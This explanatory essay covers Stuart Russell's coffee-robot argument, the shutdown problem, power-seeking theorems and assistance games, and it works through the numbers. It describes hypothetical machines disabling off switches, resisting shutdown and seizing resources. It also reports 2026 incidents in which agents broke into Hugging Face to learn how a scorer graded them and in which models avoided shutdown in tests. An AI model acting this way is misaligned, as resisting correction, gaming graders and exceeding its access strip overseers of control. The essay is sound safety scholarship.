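# Stuart Russell's "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" and machines with uncertain objectives

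## Why a fixed objective gives a machine reason to stay switched on

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, he argues that AI researchers have mistakenly defined their goal as building machines that pursue whatever objective people give them. Russell thinks a capable enough machine of this kind would be dangerous even if everyone involved meant well. He wants researchers to instead build machines that aim at what people want while remaining uncertain what that is.

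Russell sums up the danger with the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off. The errand alone therefore gives it a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to fear death or want power.

Russell was making this argument before he used coffee to illustrate it. In December 2014 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in Cambridge, reported in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* that he thought the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's arguments were more substantial than the ones critics had refuted. Russell's essay for Edge, a website that publishes scientists' essays, mentions coffee only as a drink that a household robot might learn its owner values. He used the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American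 in June 2016. He wrote that a machine cannot achieve its purpose if it is dead, so a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, credits that article with the sentence "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", although the article expresses the idea in different words. Russell did say the sentence in his 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, and told the audience to repeat it three times a day.

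### The standard model

Russell calls the ordinary way of building AI the standard model. As he describes it in *If We Succeed* (2022), people define the objective and the machine does the rest. The objective is fixed, meaning that the machine treats it as complete and certain. A route planner receives a destination and a measure such as travel time for each stretch of road, and finds the path with the lowest total. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and learns by experience which behaviour produces the highest total. Control theorists, statisticians and economists also optimise quantities that they take as given.

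Because actions have uncertain results, "the most" has to mean the most on average. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by that result's probability. Suppose delivered coffee is worth 1 and every other outcome 0. A route on which the robot delivers the coffee nine times in ten then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and a machine built on the standard model will choose it over a route with an expected utility of 0.8.

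The French theologian Antoine Arnauld proposed the rule of maximising expected value in the seventeenth century. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it a foundation by proving that any agent whose preferences satisfy a few conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that the preferences are not circular. Russell defended this condition with an example about pizza in a 2020 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. Someone who has a plain pizza, but prefers sausage to plain, pineapple to sausage and plain to pineapple, will pay for three swaps and end up with the plain pizza again.

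The words "as if" matter because Russell's argument is about how a machine behaves when it is good at achieving objectives, whatever goes on inside it. Similarly, an eyelid shuts before a finger reaches the eye without any calculation, though calculating would lead to the same action.

The usual mathematical description of a task with several steps is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the world reached the current state. An MDP also specifies rewards for what happens and usually a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward the later it arrives. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest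 expected total of discounted rewards.

### The coffee robot in numbers

In an online debate in 2019, Russell reduced the coffee argument to a toy Markov decision process. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the human switches the robot off on the way is 1%. The robot can ignore the button or press it first, which loses no reward and removes the risk.

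- Ignore the button: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- Press the button: 1 × 1 = 1

The best policy is to press the button. The specification doesn't mention survival or penalize being switched off, but no coffee arrives once the machine is off. Staying switched on is therefore an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues only because it helps achieve another goal.

The robot gains little by pressing the button, though. If pressing carried a penalty *c*, the robot would press only when *c* was smaller than the probability of a switch-off, so at 1% a penalty of 0.02 is enough to spare the human. Delay can have the same effect, since the robot does better to set out at once if pressing takes one step and the discount factor is below 0.99. Russell's claim that the robot will necessarily press holds for a button that carries no penalty and works instantly.

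A robot gains much more from disabling its off button when the task is longer. Suppose its job takes a year, it earns its reward only on completion, and it faces the same 1% risk of being switched off every day. It finishes with probability 0.99 to the power 365, or about 2.6%. Disabling the button now raises its expected reward by about 0.97, compared with 0.01 for the single errand.

The robot's objective counts only coffee, so injuring someone lowers its expected reward only if the injury makes the coffee less likely to arrive. In the slides for Russell's 2020 lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, the robot reasons that to fetch the coffee it must disable its off switch, and then that it should Taser all the other customers in Starbucks. The example is a joke, but nothing in the robot's reward function rules out the Tasering.

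### From survival to resources

By this arithmetic, anything that raises the chance of success, including survival, is worth the size of the increase. If there is a 5% chance that the café has raised its price beyond what the robot carries, a banknote from the owner's wallet is worth 0.05, five times as much as the button. A spare battery is valuable for the same reason, and so is extra computing power, which lets the machine search through more plans and find a better one.

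The general argument comes from Omohundro (2008), who set out in *The Basic AI Drives* to show that harmless goals are not enough to make an AI system harmless. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals unchanged. The last tendency follows from the same reasoning as the others, because reprogramming the coffee robot to make tea would result in less coffee. He called these tendencies drives and defined them as "present unless explicitly counteracted". His argument is therefore about what happens by default, and it leaves open how hard the drives would be to counteract.

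Survival is only a means to the robot's objective. A robot that could rely on a copy of itself to finish the errand would have little reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Omohundro listed copying as one way a system might protect itself, since losing one copy would not destroy it completely.

Russell adopted the argument for any primary goal. In his undated slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he states that a machine improves its odds of success by ensuring its own continued existence and the integrity of its goal, and by acquiring computational, physical and financial resources. How many resources it would acquire depends on the goal. For one cup of coffee, more resources add almost nothing once success is nearly certain. "Calculate pi", one of the examples in the slides, has no such limit, because the digits never end and more computers always yield more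 of them. The 2003 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook reported a similar suggestion by Marvin Minsky, that a program for solving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, might take over all the resources of Earth to build more powerful computers.

A later version of the coffee robot appears in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. The robot has to cross a street and avoids a truck for the reason Russell gave. The page then extends this reasoning to matter and energy, which are useful for almost every goal.

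### The King Midas problem

A machine that guards its off switch is dangerous mainly when its objective differs from what people want, and Russell worries that nobody can tell a machine exactly what people want. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and died when his food and drink did too.

A small omission from an objective can do great damage, for a mathematical reason. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) says that a system optimising over *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often set the rest to extreme values. For example, a self-driving car's objective might count only the time of arrival at the airport and leave out safety. Each cut to the safety margin would then save a few seconds with no penalty in the objective, so nothing in the objective stops the car from cutting the margin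 to its limit. A variable that doesn't affect arrival time, such as the choice of radio station, can take any value.

Adding whatever was missing from an objective does not necessarily make it safe. In the interview with Carroll, Russell imagined a machine whose only goal is to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial concentration. The simplest plan is to get rid of the people whose economic activity produces it. If a rule forbids killing anyone, the machine can run a decades-long social media campaign to persuade people that having children is immoral, and the human race still dies out. Incomplete requests between people do little damage because the listener shares the speaker's background knowledge. A taxi driver who hears "take me to the airport" does not drive into San Francisco Bay when the bridge has fallen down.

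Russell thinks nobody could complete a list of what people want, because some of the entries do not exist yet. No book on human needs records what colour people would like the sky to be, since nobody has tried changing it. People are also unsure whether they will like something until they have experienced it. Russell has never tried durian, a pungent fruit that some people love and others cannot bear, and he does not know whether he would like it.

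These examples do not prove that every written objective must fail, since a later carbon dioxide rule might work where the first two did not. In *If We Succeed*, Russell claims only that there is very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly outside the laboratory. He accepts the standard model where the machine's scope of action is narrow enough for people to state everything that matters, as in winning at Go.

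The coffee argument explains why a misstated objective is a danger and not just a nuisance. Engineers cope with imperfect specifications by stopping the machine, correcting it and starting it again, and the law requires robots above a certain size to have a big red off switch for this purpose. But the machine evaluates a correction by the objective it already has, so the correction counts as a loss. Russell told Carroll that if a machine takes its objective as certain, a person shouting that it is destroying the world is just noise to it.

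In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere", we had better be sure of the purpose we put into it. The coffee argument gives a reason to expect that capable machines will be hard to interfere with. Russell compares planning to simply switch one off to planning to beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world champion at Go, by playing a better move. His remedy is to make the machine uncertain about its objective, so that it learns something about that objective when a person reaches for the switch.

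### What the argument assumes

The calculation depends on four assumptions about the machine. The first is that it plans, meaning that it chooses actions by their predicted results. A thermostat has an objective of a sort, but it doesn't compare possible outcomes, so it does nothing to prevent being unplugged. The planning need not be perfect. Russell grants that exact optimisation is computationally infeasible in many situations, but a machine only has to plan well enough to predict that being switched off would keep it from achieving its objective.

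The machine's model of the world also has to include the possibility that someone will stop it. AlphaGo looks perhaps fifty moves ahead, but its states are board positions, and none of them represents the program being switched off. If the coffee robot's MDP had no off state, both plans would score 1, so the button would make no difference. The machine also needs some way to prevent being stopped, or it has no second plan to compare with the first.

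Finally, the machine has to value only its stated objective. If the coffee robot incurs a penalty of 0.05 for pressing the button, the value of that plan drops to 0.95, below the 0.99 for setting out at once. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador direct much of their criticism at this assumption, because they see no reason why engineers able to build such a machine would leave out the penalty.

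## The reply that limited goals and ordinary safeguards are enough

In September 2019, LeCun and Zador argued in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They wrote that evolution gave some animals that drive and that nobody needs to give it to a machine. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted the article on Facebook. Russell answered in the comments with his toy coffee problem, in which a robot without that drive still disables the human. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, then asked LeCun to respond. A transcript is available as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

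LeCun said that he understood the argument, but that it mattered only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He wrote that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would put safeguard terms in the objective of any powerful machine, along with a way to add more when it misbehaved. If all that failed, he argued, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine solely to stop it, and the second would win because it was specialized. Zador added that a robot that kills people runs a considerable risk of retaliation.

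### Goals that end

LeCun is right that a robot has no reason to resist being switched off once it has delivered the coffee. But people are most likely to want to stop it in the middle of the errand, for example when it is about to knock over another customer, and it still has its full reason to resist then because the coffee hasn't been delivered.

A one-off goal also restrains a machine less than it seems to if the machine maximises its chance of reaching that goal. Suppose one robot has a 99% chance of bringing the coffee, a second robot sent as a reserve raises the chance to 99.9%, and a third raises it to 99.99%. Each robot adds less than the one before, but if the objective counts only whether the coffee arrives, any increase is a reason to send another. The machine can therefore use unlimited means to get one cup. A small penalty for using resources would prevent this, but someone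 has to remember to include it. With a penalty of 0.005 per extra robot, the machine would send the second, which adds 0.009 to the chance of success, but not the third, which adds only 0.0009.

LeCun's own proposed agent has an open-ended goal. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes his description of an agent that tries to minimise a built-in cost "over the long run". Such an agent always has something left to protect.

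Another way to limit a machine is to have it accept any plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for this approach. Suppose the coffee robot accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Setting out at once has a 99% chance, so the robot has no need to disable anybody. But pressing the button first has a 100% chance, so that plan also qualifies, and the robot may adopt whichever one it considers first.

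The threshold also stops protecting the off switch when people become more likely to use it. If the chance of a switch-off rises from 1% to 6%, setting out at once succeeds only 94% of the time, which is below the 95% threshold, so the robot must look for a plan that lowers the risk. On the year-long job, the robot has about a 2.6% chance of finishing if it leaves the switch alone, so it would have to resist from the first day to meet the same threshold. Designers could let the robot give up whenever no harmless plan is good enough, which would make it safer, but it would abandon many difficult jobs.

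### The cost of resisting people

The coffee calculation can include Zador's point about retaliation. If resisting has a chance *c* of making the robot fail, perhaps because the police arrive, the robot resists only when *c* is below the 1% risk of being switched off. Assaulting someone in a busy café is surely riskier than that, so a coffee robot of ordinary powers has a good reason not to resist.

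This protection weakens as the stakes rise. On the year-long job, a plan of resistance that fails half the time still raises the robot's chance of success from 2.6% to 50%. A more capable machine can also find safer ways to resist, and only the safest one matters when it decides whether to resist. Zador doubted that killing people would be the optimal plan, because an omnipotent robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

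LeCun's second machine, which he compared to a police officer with authority only over other machines, would keep *c* high. Bengio, summarising what he took to be Russell's worry, said that this second machine would be armed and could itself have a wrong objective.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes make an early sacrifice to control whether somebody later presses its shutdown button. Thornley calls an agent patient if it will accept less now to get more later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice for this control. The proof assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes and that its preferences are not circular, along with a few other conditions.

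In Thornley's example, an agent tries to discover facts. To be of much use, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. Suppose people will switch it off at the second step unless it spends the first step preventing them. If it works normally, it finds 50 facts and is switched off. If it prevents the shutdown, it finds none at the first step and 101 at the second, which it prefers. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later facts are worth 50.5 at the start, slightly more than the 50 it loses. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth about 91, so the agent would give up to 90 facts to stay on.

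An impatient agent would be easier to switch off, and Thornley considers training agents to be impatient, but long projects need patience. The theorem also covers agents that would rather be off than on, which will give up something they value to get the button pressed. In either case, people keep control only if interfering with the switch always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

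### Safeguards in the objective

LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would kill people but which nobody would build. An essay on the website Human Progress proposes a strong safeguard, a clause that sets the machine's reward to zero if it ever resists being shut down or reprogrammed. Under this clause, the coffee robot compares 0.99 for setting out with 0 for pressing the button. Even on the year-long job, it prefers a 2.6% chance of success to no reward. Unlike a fixed penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh, the clause removes the entire gain.

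The weak point is the word "resist". Let *d* be the probability that a given act of resistance triggers the clause. Resisting is then worth 1 − *d*, and on the year-long job the clause deters the robot only if *d* is above about 97%. *d* must be that high for every method available to the robot. Thornley points out that blocking a button is only one method, and that an agent might also mislead people, threaten them or enlist other agents. Engineers could train against each of these and end up with an agent that avoids those methods but has no general aversion to interfering with the switch.

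Russell gave a similar answer in the debate. A safeguard written into the objective is part of the objective, so people can leave things out of it too. He saw "no hope" of working out the right objective in advance and installing it in the machine.

The Human Progress essay also recommends goals that apply only while the machine is running. A machine with such goals can still favor a longer run, since it can bring more reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried to train agents that collect coins in small grid worlds to be indifferent to how long they run. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects both coins. A perfectly indifferent agent presses it half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a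 thousand coins. Thorstad thinks this gives up a lot for safety.

LeCun did not expect the first set of safeguards to be complete. He said that early jetliners lost wings and engineers fixed the problem. He also cited his own employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that was not especially intelligent but reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because governments and companies amend laws and incentives all the time when bad effects appear.

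Russell is more convincing on whether competent firms deploy bad objectives. LeCun can fairly answer that the firm changed the objective, but the change was easy partly because a system that ranks posts does not plan to avoid being replaced. Near the end of the exchange, LeCun suggested that the two men disagreed about the risk of building a powerful machine whose objective is bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable". The coffee argument explains how an objective could become un-modifiable, since the machine would have reason to block changes to it. Any mechanism for making those changes therefore needs protection from the machine.

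Bengio thought part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability that people will solve the problem, while Russell was not.

### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

LeCun now asks for something stricter than safeguard terms. He wants machines that, by construction, can only fulfil the goals people give them and must obey safety guardrails while doing so. In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun disagreed, writing that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. The blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*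 (2026) reproduces his post.

Unlike a penalty, a guardrail of this kind removes a plan from the machine's options, so the coffee robot sets out at once whether the coffee is worth 1 or 1 million. If LeCun can build such a machine, a more valuable goal will not make it cross the guardrail. But somebody must still define the forbidden plans, and the machine follows the standard model when choosing among the rest.

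Bengio shares Russell's worry about goals but has a different remedy. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares his proposed predictor to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favouring any outcome. LeCun expects people to stay in charge of machines that have goals. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he told the Google executive James Manyika that people will direct AI systems much as a professor directs doctoral students, even when the systems are better at solving the problems.

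### How many goals favour staying switched on

Russell told Vanity Fair that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a narrower claim, about most goals, not all, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves three others open. A random goal assigns each of the four outcomes a value drawn from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so a quarter of goals favour shutdown and three quarters favour staying on. If staying on left 99 outcomes open, 99% of goals would favour it.

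Swapping values gives the same answer. If a goal ranks shutdown first, exchanging the value of shutdown with that of any of the other three outcomes produces a goal that favours staying on. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that do not. Turner and colleagues used this kind of symmetry to show that, in many Markov decision processes, most reward functions make it optimal for a far-sighted agent to keep its options open.

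The three-quarters figure assumes that goals are drawn at random, which is not how engineers choose them. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to connect the mathematics to training. They assumed, as Thorstad explains, that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. Swapping the rewards for situations the agent has never met does not change its behaviour in training, so in a suitably constructed new situation, most of these reward functions favour staying on.

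Thorstad thinks the assumption is implausible. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an unattended albino snake just because no lesson covered albino snakes. Trained models also apply what they learn to new situations. Turner later made a different criticism, that people are wrong to treat a reward function as the trained system's goal. Reward strengthens some of the system's tendencies during training, but the system need not end up pursuing reward. Thorstad also cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, another critic of the general argument.

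These objections undermine the figure of three quarters as a forecast, but they do not show that the true share is lower. Companies train agents to finish tasks, which an agent can rarely do while it is off. Companies can also train agents to stop on request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent could likewise prefer to stay on until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. Thornley doubts whether training can make the preference for stopping on request general and strong enough.

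### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Thorstad reviews tests in which some language models avoided shutdown while they had a task to finish, and a dispute over whether unclear instructions explain the results. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They acted mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their tasks, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

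The break-in is a clear case of an instrumental goal, since knowing how the scorer worked seemed useful for passing the agents' tasks. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, lists shared infrastructure and credentials among their other motives, and Omohundro expected capable systems to acquire resources of this kind. OpenAI also reported, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), that the agents rarely gave up even when a task appeared impossible. A satisficing machine with permission to fail would have stopped once the task appeared impossible.

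The evidence for self-preservation is weaker. METR found that some of the agents gave up their own runs to help the group, as the coffee argument predicts if staying on is only a means and others can carry on the work. A month before the break-in, METR's June 2026 progress report described agents that overreached to complete hard tasks, but METR knew of none that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Bengio is more alarmed. According to the abstract of his talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, researchers observe more deception and self-preservation as AI systems get better at reasoning and planning.

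The Human Progress essay attributes such behaviour in tests to role-play, since a model given a story about a cornered machine will continue the story. That may be correct, in which case the tests are weak evidence about any lasting goal. The essay concedes that role-play can have the same effects as real deception, and advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. Neither the tests nor the break-in shows how an agent with a year of work at stake would respond to a clear order to stop, the situation in which the coffee calculation predicts the strongest resistance.

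LeCun has not changed his mind. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called the recent incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the enclosures meant to isolate the agents. He also said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. Russell could agree with that, because getting exactly what one asks for can be the problem, as it was for King Midas. LeCun's diagnosis is also hard to reconcile with his 2019 argument, when he thought it absurd that people able to build powerful machines would fail to give them proper safeguards. By his own account, a leading company has now failed to do so. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the break-in, but his reply to Russell also requires developers to build them.

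## How uncertainty about human preferences can make a machine accept being switched off

Penalties and guardrails restrain a machine whose fixed objective still gives it a reason to resist. Russell wants to remove the reason. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates the three principles that he proposed for this purpose in *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can.
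2. The machine is uncertain at first what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean how people would rank entire futures, taking into account everything they care about. The machine's own survival therefore matters only if it helps people. He defines behaviour just as broadly, including commands, permissions, inaction, and even the objects and institutions that people have made, so reaching for an off switch also counts as behaviour.

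### Assistance games

In 2016, before the book came out, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell published a mathematical model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Russell now calls models of this kind assistance games. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function by watching how somebody behaves. In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world and share one payoff, which depends on the person's preferences. The person knows these preferences, but the robot starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for what they might be, and revises it as it watches the person.

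Alan Fern and colleagues had already studied digital assistants that infer a user's hidden goal and help the user reach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit that work and say their main difference is that they treat the person as a player in a game, whose strategy can vary.

A person can choose an action partly for what it teaches the robot. In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell gives an example in which a person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, and the robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Two staples are worth the most by themselves, at $1.02, but the robot would take them as a sign that the person much prefers staples and would make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If the person makes one of each, the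 robot learns that the two values are close and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is an assistance game small enough to solve by hand. The robot is considering an action that has some value U to the person, and it does not know U. It has three moves. It can act at once, bypassing the person by disabling the switch or in some other way. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and accepting the person's decision. Being off counts as 0, so U is positive if the action would leave the person better off than no action. The person and the robot both receive the payoff shown here:

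| Robot's move | If the person chooses "off" | If the person chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the robot's best alternative. Acting at once has an expected utility of E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible, and switching itself off has 0. So:

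Δ = E[payoff from deferring] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the person knows U and chooses rationally, allowing the action when U is zero or more and pressing the switch when U is negative. Δ then cannot be negative, for these reasons:

1. When U is zero or more, the person allows the action and deferring pays U. When U is negative, the person presses the switch and deferring pays 0. Deferring therefore always pays the larger of U and 0.
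2. The larger of U and 0 is never less than U and never less than 0. Whatever U turns out to be, deferring pays at least as much as either alternative.
3. A payoff that is at least as high in every case is also at least as high on average. The expected utility of deferring is therefore no lower than E[U] and no lower than 0, so Δ is at least 0.

Δ is positive when the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Deferring does better than acting at once only when U is negative, because the person then prevents some harm. It does better than switching off only when U is positive, because the person then gets a benefit. Δ is the smaller of these two average gains:

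- over acting at once: Pr(U < 0) × the average harm when U is negative
- over switching off: Pr(U > 0) × the average benefit when U is positive

If the robot assigns some probability to harm and some to benefit, both gains are positive, and so is Δ. If it is certain that the action is good, the gain over acting at once is 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer deferring.

In his 2020 lecture slides, Russell describes the uncertain robot's reasoning. The person might switch the robot off, but only if it is doing something wrong. The robot doesn't know what counts as wrong, but it doesn't want to do anything wrong, so it should let the person switch it off.

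The coffee robot reasoned differently because it modeled the human as equally likely to end the errand whether or not it was going well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that uncertainty doesn't help if the robot keeps this view of people. It has to believe that the person's decision depends on how good the action is. If the person allows the action with a fixed probability *p*, whatever U is, deferring is worth *p* × E[U]. That can never exceed the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot gains nothing by waiting for the person's decision.

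In an ordinary Markov decision process, a machine that is unsure of its reward function can replace the possible rewards with their average and behave in exactly the same way. This is why AI researchers could ignore uncertainty about objectives for so long. Russell points out that averaging fails when the machine can get more evidence about the objective before it acts.

### A hotel booking and the value of information

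*Human Compatible* illustrates the result with a digital assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through the figures. The assistant treats the booking's value to the owner as equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. The average is 10, so the assistant books if its only other option is to do nothing.

Now suppose the assistant asks first. There is a 60% chance that the booking has a positive value, and its average value in those cases is 30. Otherwise the owner refuses and the payoff is 0.

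- Book at once: 10
- Ask first: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Δ is 8, which is also the average harm that asking avoids. Without asking, the assistant would make an unwanted booking 40% of the time, with an average harm of 20 per unwanted booking, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

In a second version the assistant is more confident, and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ is only 0.5. The chance of an unwanted booking has fallen to a quarter, from 40% to 10%, and so has the average loss from one, from 20 to 5. The incentive is therefore a sixteenth of its former size. It is still positive, but the theorem assumes that asking is no trouble for the owner. If answering the question reduced the value to the owner by even 1 unit, the confident assistant would do better to book without asking.

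The result closely resembles a theorem about information that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, revises its probabilities correctly when it learns something, and gives up nothing to get information. Then its expected utility is never lower if it learns before choosing. Whatever it learns, it can still choose what it would have chosen otherwise, and sometimes it will find a better option. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive or negative.

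Unlike Good's agent, a robot that defers must accept the person's decision even if it thinks the person is mistaken. This makes no difference if the person never errs.

### People who make mistakes

People make mistakes. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extend the game to a person who sometimes makes the wrong choice, mostly when little is at stake. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action of value U. They use the formula

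π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone the person is. As β approaches 0 the person stops making mistakes, and as it grows the decision approaches a coin toss. With β at 10, the person wrongly allows an action worth −5 about 38% of the time, but wrongly blocks one worth 30 only about 5% of the time.

They also assume that the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive to defer is then

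Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

The robot would expect to lose |μ|Pr(C) if the person overruled it at random, independently of U. Here C is a correction, in which the person overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot's best guess is to act, and a correction means pressing the switch. If μ is negative, its best guess is to stay off, and a correction means letting it go ahead. Pr(C) is the probability of a correction, and |μ| is the average loss from a random one.

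The other product, σ²E[π′], is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U. The variance σ² measures how uncertain the robot is about U. The slope of π, written π′, is how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, and E[π′] is its average over the robot's beliefs. A sensible person has a positive slope. Someone who would give the same answer whatever U was has a slope of zero and cannot help the robot.

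The formula follows from a standard fact about bell curves, that the average of U × π(U) equals μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. This average is the expected utility of deferring. If μ is positive, the best alternative has expected utility μ, and subtracting it leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the person presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative has expected utility 0, so there is nothing to subtract, and the term μE[π] is already negative.

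Suppose μ is 10 and σ is 30, roughly the spread in the hotel example. If the person makes no errors, the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is 11.3 − 3.7 = 7.6. If the person makes ordinary mistakes, with β at 10, Δ is 9.9 − 3.9 = 6.0. That is about a fifth lower but still positive, so the robot still defers.

In the paper's example of a robot that should not defer, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is confident about what it should do, so σ is small, and the toddler's decisions have little to do with how well the car is driving, so β is large. With μ at 40, σ at 10 and β at 100, the toddler would stop the car about 40% of the time. The expected loss from these stops is about 16 and the expected gain only about 0.2, so Δ is roughly −16. The car should therefore keep driving and not offer the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that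 the argument concerns limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

Most people would agree about the toddler. But the formula contains only the robot's beliefs about U and about the person's judgment, so a robot with too much confidence in itself, or too little in adults, would treat an adult the same way. A robot with a fixed objective is the extreme case of this overconfidence. It is completely certain of U, so σ is 0 and only the loss remains. It then has a reason to bypass anyone who might make a mistake, and it is indifferent between bypassing and deferring to someone who never does.

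### What too much uncertainty costs

Because Δ rises with σ, a designer might want to make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this idea by modeling a designer who builds a robot for customers with different preferences. The robot receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants, and the designer can program it to give that signal less weight than it should.

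Owners did best on average when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. More uncertainty than that strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. For example, a travel assistant that discounts everything it knows about its owner has no good way to choose which of fifty hotels to suggest, and in this game the owner can only accept or refuse the one it proposes.

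Dragan told Skeptic that AI gains a lot of power from "appropriate uncertainty" about its objective. An uncertain machine can be cautious about some decisions and not others. In an example from Russell, a program that labels photographs treats every error as equally serious, labels a person as a gorilla, and causes a public relations disaster. A program that was uncertain how serious different errors are could label the safe cases, answer "don't know" for others, and ask people about them.

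### Coffee as evidence

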